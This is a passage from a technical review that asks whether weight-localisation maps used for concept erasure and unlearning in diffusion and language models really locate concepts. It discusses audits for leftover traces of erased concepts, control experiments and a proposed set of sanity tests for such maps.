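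The two kinds of edit should differ in what the model draws instead of the erased concept. If an edit has destroyed "dog" but left the guidance intact, the prompt still steers the model towards dogs, so it should settle on a similar concept. If the edit has disrupted the guidance, the images should be more varied, like those from a blank prompt. Lu and colleagues tested this on v1.4 by gradually strengthening each edit and tracking the CLIP representations of 25 images per concept. Gradient ascent tended to produce a consistent replacement, as did the task-vector method, which trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more and then changes the original weights in the opposite direction. Two versions of ESD gave more varied images.

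Lu and colleagues also ran several kinds of tests for remaining traces on seven methods, using ten objects and three art styles. The usual checks gave these results:

| Method | Erased concept recognised (%) | Unrelated concepts recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6 | 71.3 |
| ESD, U-Net | 1.0 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 60.4 |
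| STEREO | 0.0 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look successful when the model is prompted with the erased concept's name. In the stricter tests, the last three generally left fewer traces of the concept than the others, but they also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. This damage may be a side effect of thorough removal. But a model that draws everything worse would also draw the erased concept worse, so general damage may account for part of the apparent removal.

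The two categories are not clear-cut either. STEREO and the task-vector method passed some of the tests for traces and did less well on others, so one test isn't enough to tell which category a method belongs to. Lu and colleagues add that it is often unclear what an ideal edit would do, such as whether erasing Van Gogh should also affect Edvard Munch.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, looked for traces of the erased concepts in the activations. They audited six erasure methods on 13 concepts, using only cases where they had confirmed that the original model drew the concept and the edited one did not. They then tested whether the edited model still responded to information about the concept taken from the original model. It often responded to information about objects and nudity, and much more strongly than to random information of the same kind.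 It responded little to information about most art styles and copyrighted subjects.

A positive result in this audit doesn't prove that the edited model had kept the concept, because the original model supplied information that the edited one may have used to reconstruct it. Some of the images that the detector accepted contained only a texture or part typical of the object. A negative result applies only to the intervention and strength that the researchers tried.

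Studies using these stricter tests have mostly omitted the methods that locate individual weights. Lu and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, *EMMA* and the benchmark with 100 erased concepts all leave out SalUn, ANT and CAD. Schioppa and colleagues combined SalUn's mask with ESD's loss, and *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* compares its method with SalUn, but both studies measure the generated images, not traces inside the model.

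SalUn, ANT and CAD all target the condition direction δ(c), which is how the prompt steers the model. An audit therefore seems more likely to find that an edited model avoids the concept than that it has lost the ability to draw it. However, zeroing weights could also destroy part of what the model needs to draw the concept.

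## Does a successful edit show that the map was right?

Suppose a developer computes a map for the English springer, edits the weights it marks, and finds that the model no longer draws springers. To conclude that the marked weights held the concept, the developer would also need to know that the same edit to other weights would have failed, which one successful edit doesn't show.

The same inference is common in research on language models. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, list more than a dozen studies that checked a localisation by intervening at the location it suggested. They object that this check does not show whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, or whether an edit elsewhere would have worked as well.

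### Facts edited where they are not stored

Hase and colleagues tested the inference on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They chose 652 facts that the model completes correctly and ran causal tracing for each one on the feed-forward layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. Then they used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one feed-forward matrix, to make the model give a false answer, for instance that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They repeated the edit at nine different layers and scored each attempt by how much of the possible gain in probability it achieved:

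$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(\text{false}) - p_{\text{original}}(\text{false})}{1 - p_{\text{original}}(\text{false})}$$

If tracing shows where to edit, the score should be higher where tracing finds the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing result and the score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. In a regression over all nine layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

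That tiny gain somewhat overstates the case against tracing, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But the researchers also tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and three more editing methods. Across all these combinations, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, even though 41.5% remained unexplained on average. It helped most when the editing task closely resembled tracing, requiring the model to recover the right answer from a noisy prompt.

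Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Information builds up from layer to layer, and a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing finds where the model carries the information, which may not be the best place to change it. If so, a successful edit is not evidence for the localisation, and a failed one doesn't refute it.

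### Unlearning with a known location

Causal tracing might be a poor way to find facts. Two groups avoided this problem by choosing in advance where a model would store new information.

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) first tested three existing localisation methods on two language models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The models had to forget a tenth of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Each method selected 10% of the rows in the second matrices of the feed-forward layers, and further training could change only those rows. On both models, choosing 10% of the rows at random gave a better balance between forgetting and retention than any of the three methods.

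Next, they trained a model on the material it should keep, then taught it the material it would later have to forget by updating only a random 10% of the rows. To make it forget, they trained either those same rows or a random 10% elsewhere. Knowing the true location made no significant difference across four unlearning methods and two models (all p-values were above 0.3). Five random seeds aren't enough to prove that the two choices are equally good, but the average difference in the main score, which runs from 0 to 1, was never more than 0.018.

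The researchers also tried a more direct training target, the layer outputs of a model that had never seen the material. The wrong rows could still reproduce those outputs about as well as the right ones.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) taught language models the personal details of invented people. Training on each group of people could change only its own set of individual weights, a random 5% of those eligible. After unlearning, they measured how well the changes distinguished these storage weights from the others. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen storage weight gets a higher change score than a randomly chosen other weight, so guessing would give 0.5.

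The best ordinary method, SimNPO, made the smaller model forget email addresses almost as well as an edit restricted to the weights that actually stored them. Yet its localization AUC was only 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the restricted edit. This shows that an edit can succeed without correctly locating the stored information.

The location did seem to matter after further training. Boglioni and colleagues trained the edited models on other people's details, then counted how many of the forgotten profiles leaked. The model with the restricted edit leaked the fewest email addresses, although SimNPO was equally resistant for phone numbers and driver's licences. The two edits also use different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. Still, it suggests that a concept staying forgotten after further training may be better evidence for a map than its immediate disappearance.

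In both studies, the researchers forced the information into a fixed set of weights, whereas ordinary training may not confine it to any particular set. *Storage Is Not Strategy*, a 2026 paper also about language models, treats localisation as only one input to the choice of which weights to update.

### An edit that works in only one layer

In diffusion models, by contrast, the best-known control found that the edit's success depended on its location. DiffQuickFix, the closed-form edit by Basu and colleagues, worked only in the text-encoder layer that causal tracing had identified. After the same edit to any of the other eleven self-attention layers, the CLIP score for the unwanted content stayed high, averaged over objects, styles and facts. In the paper's sample images, R2D2 becomes a generic robot only after the edit to the traced layer.

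The contrast with GPT-J may come partly from the editing methods. ROME is optimized to find a change that makes the model give the desired answer, so its edit can outweigh what the other layers contribute. DiffQuickFix only makes a layer respond to "Van Gogh" as it already responds to "painting", which has little effect if that layer normally contributes little to the style.

DiffQuickFix is therefore close to a second tracing experiment, which makes its agreement with causal tracing less surprising. Its failure in the other layers doesn't show that a stronger edit there would also fail. But a tightly constrained edit that works in only one layer is better evidence about location than an edit that could succeed almost anywhere. This result applies only to the text encoder.

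### Why a random mask can also work

Masked fine-tuning gives an edit much more freedom. For a small change, the effect on a model's output is roughly the sum of each weight's slope times its change. Let *g* be the list of slopes and g_S the part of it inside a mask *S*. To shift the output by an amount *D*, the weights in *S* must change by at least

$$\lVert \Delta\theta_S \rVert = \frac{D}{\lVert g_S \rVert}$$

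where ‖·‖ is the length of the list as a vector. A random mask that keeps a share *r* of the weights also keeps about a share *r* of the squared slopes. The change it needs is therefore about 1/√r times as long as the change needed without a mask. For half of the weights this is a factor of 1.4, and for 1% a factor of 10. A saliency map keeps the steepest slopes, so a smaller change is enough and training may be faster. A real edit has to work for many prompts at once, which this calculation ignores, but half of Stable Diffusion v1.4's U-Net still provides 430 million adjustable weights.

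In image classifiers, Habbati and colleagues found that accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0% whether they used SalUn's mask, a random mask of the same size or no mask. For each forgotten class in CIFAR-10, the most common wrong prediction was also the same in all three cases. The network and the loss seem to have determined the outcome, with little influence from the mask.

They then trained only the earlier layers, which should have been the wrong location because gradients were largest near the output. The last block and the output layer, which together hold three quarters of the weights, stayed frozen. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to 4% or less in all 60 runs, although training usually took longer.

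The location of the edit did affect what was left inside the network. On CIFAR-100, a simple classifier trained on five examples recognised the forgotten class from the activations in 59.0% of cases after the early-layer edit, compared with 25.5% after SalUn's. A second classifier, trained on many more examples, recognised it in about 92% of cases after either edit, so SalUn's edit had rearranged the representation of the class without removing it.

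Even if the mask doesn't locate the concept, it may still protect the rest of the model. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, a 2025 paper that also concerns classifiers, suggests that SalUn's mask helps when no retained data is available, because it stops training from changing weights that may be irrelevant to the forgotten data. When retained data is available, training on it already provides that protection.

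Whether this applies to diffusion models is unsettled. *Boosting Alignment for Post-Unlearning Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) suggests that SalUn's map may not select only units related to one class, but this is a possible explanation for SalUn's results, not a test result. In support of the map, Fan and colleagues show sample images in which a random mask gave worse results. Habbati and colleagues did not study image generators and say that their findings don't challenge SalUn's results on them.

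### What zeroing adds

Setting weights to zero involves no training, so the model cannot learn a new response to the prompt. If the concept disappears, generating it depended on those weights in some way. Zeroing is therefore stronger evidence of necessity than masked fine-tuning.

However, the model may need those weights for pictures in general, not just for the concept. Suppose zeroing some weights makes every picture slightly blurred. A classifier might then still recognise golf balls but not springers, which it distinguishes from other dogs by fine details. Accuracy on springers would collapse even though none of the zeroed weights were specific to them.

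Nguyen and colleagues' results for CAD on v1.4 allow a check on this, because they measured both the erased class and the other nine. Dividing the fall in accuracy on the erased class by the average fall on the others gives a rough measure of specificity:

| Where CAD zeroes weights | Fall on the erased class (points) | Fall on the others (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | 76.4 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
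| Self-attention | 72.9 | 20.2 | 3.6 |
| Cross-attention | 52.8 | 35.9 | 1.5 |
| Residual connections | 59.2 | 57.3 | 1.0 |

The ratio of 1.0 for the residual connections indicates general damage, which a test on the erased class alone would have missed. In the feed-forward layers, neither general damage nor the fragility of particular classes can explain most of the effect. Each class was the target once and a control nine times, so a fragile class would also have collapsed when it was a control.

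### How much overlap is chance?

Researchers can test some properties of a map without editing anything, by comparing it with another map. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the number of weights that both maps mark divided by the number that at least one of them marks. If two random maps each mark a share *r* of the weights, both mark a given weight with probability r², and at least one marks it with probability 2r − r². The expected overlap is therefore

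$$J_0 = \frac{r^2}{2r-r^2} = \frac{r}{2-r}$$

| Share of weights in each map | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.333 |
| 10% | 0.053 |
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 |

The first row still matters in practice. For example, *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) ran SalUn with a 50% mask. In a network with 860 million weights, the overlap of two random halves varies only in the fifth decimal place. The overlap of almost any two real maps will therefore differ significantly from chance, so the size of the difference is more useful to know than its significance.

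By this standard, Habbati and colleagues' maps for different classes overlap modestly, although the researchers call the overlap heavy. It was 0.397 on CIFAR-10, so two maps share about 57% of their marked weights, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers conclude that the maps are not specific, because each one overlaps about as much (0.395) with a map computed from the retained images. But specific maps would also have low overlap between classes, and so would very noisy ones.

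Telling these possibilities apart requires comparing two maps of the *same* class, computed from separate sets of photographs. An overlap of 0.9 would suggest that the maps are stable and that the differences between classes are meaningful, while 0.4 would suggest that the maps are mostly noise. The published comparison includes other classes, retained images and random labels, but not a second map of the same class. The edits that worked equally well with a random mask are therefore stronger evidence against the map than its overlap figures.

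The simple formula also assumes that the marked weights are spread evenly over the network. Suppose two maps each mark 1% of all weights, but all of these weights lie in the same tenth of the network because gradients are larger there. Each map then marks 10% of that part, and the expected overlap is 0.053, ten times the value in the table, even if the weights within that part are chosen at random. A fair chance level must therefore come from random maps that mark as many weights in each layer as the real maps do.

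### Scrambling the model

Earlier research on pixel saliency faced a similar problem, because a map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of saliency maps for image classifiers. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working backwards, and recomputed the map. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

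Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps after the weights were randomised. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Plain gradients and the simpler GradCAM passed both tests.

Methods that multiply each gradient by the pixel's value still produced maps with a visible bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, because the pixel values shape the product. However, the signs of the values in these maps soon became unrelated to those in the original map. CAD and ConceptPrune also use the weight's own value as a factor in their scores, so large weights may rank highly for any concept. Comparing each ranking with a ranking by weight size alone would show how much the rest of the calculation contributes.

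The first test needs adapting for weight maps. Randomising a network changes the role of the weight in each position, so most maps would change a great deal from weight to weight, and even a poor method could pass. Comparing how many marked weights fall in each layer would be more informative. If an untrained U-Net gives nearly the same distribution as a trained one, the distribution reflects the architecture, not the concept. Researchers could also randomise only some layers and see whether the map changes in the untouched ones.

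The second test would take a great deal of computation if it meant retraining Stable Diffusion on shuffled captions, but a simpler version needs no retraining. Habbati and colleagues recomputed their maps using the same photographs with random labels. On CIFAR-10, the new maps had an overlap of 0.674 with the originals, far more than maps for different classes had with each other. The photographs therefore seem to influence the map more than the labels do, though the researchers caution that this test mixes the two effects. A similar test for a diffusion model would compute a "springer" map from springer photographs captioned "church".

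Failing such a test isn't always decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of weight randomisation tests depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images were built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label.

### A set of tests for weight maps

Together, these experiments suggest six tests for a weight map. Some researchers have already run parts of them on diffusion models.

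| Test | Result that would support the map | Closest existing test on a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Compare maps from separate prompt sets | Much more overlap than between maps for different concepts | ANT tracked how many weights its maps share, but did not compare two independent sets |
| Edit with a random mask matched for size and layer | The random mask works clearly less well | Fan and colleagues' random mask on a CIFAR-10 model, judged from sample images |
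| Edit with the mask of an unrelated concept | The wrong mask works clearly less well | For zeroing, CAD's results on the other nine classes; the SalUn and ANT papers report none for masked fine-tuning |
| Plot a removal curve | The target disappears long before other concepts | CAD varied the share of zeroed weights on v1.4, without a random control |
| Try unseen prompts | The effect carries over to new wording | CAD zeroed weights chosen with the prompt "naked" and tested v1.4 on I2P |
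| Scramble the weights or captions | The map changes substantially | The SalUn, ANT and CAD papers report none |

The unrelated mask matters because a saliency map could beat a random one by selecting weights that are easy to train for any purpose. To test this, a researcher would train the model to forget springers while changing only the weights on the church map. If the church map works as well as the springer map and both beat a random mask, the maps have found generally sensitive weights. The springer map is evidence of something specific to springers only if it beats both controls. With zeroing, the same comparison needs no extra edits, because the experiment that erases churches already shows how zeroing the church weights affects springers.

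For a removal curve, the program zeroes progressively more weights in order of their scores and measures the target concept and several others after each step. Repeating this in random order within each layer shows how much damage comes from removing that many weights, regardless of their scores. A curve also avoids relying on a single cut-off, which can make a map look better or worse than it is.

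Results on new prompts are harder to interpret with masked fine-tuning, because the training may generalise well even if the map does not. A careful experiment would use separate sets of prompts to compute the map, train the edit and test it. It would also run the control masks with the same training and test prompts. If every mask suppresses the concept for new prompts, the suppression is due to the training rather than the map.

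Repeated runs are also necessary, especially to show that a map makes no difference. Habbati and colleagues used three seeds per class and an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a preset limit. They set the limit at 5 percentage points because results on CIFAR-10 already varied by 3 to 4 points between seeds. On CIFAR-100, one of their two main measures varied too much between classes to settle the question, and they estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes instead of ten. Comparing maps takes little compute because it requires only gradients, but each control mask for fine-tuning requires another complete edit for every concept and seed.
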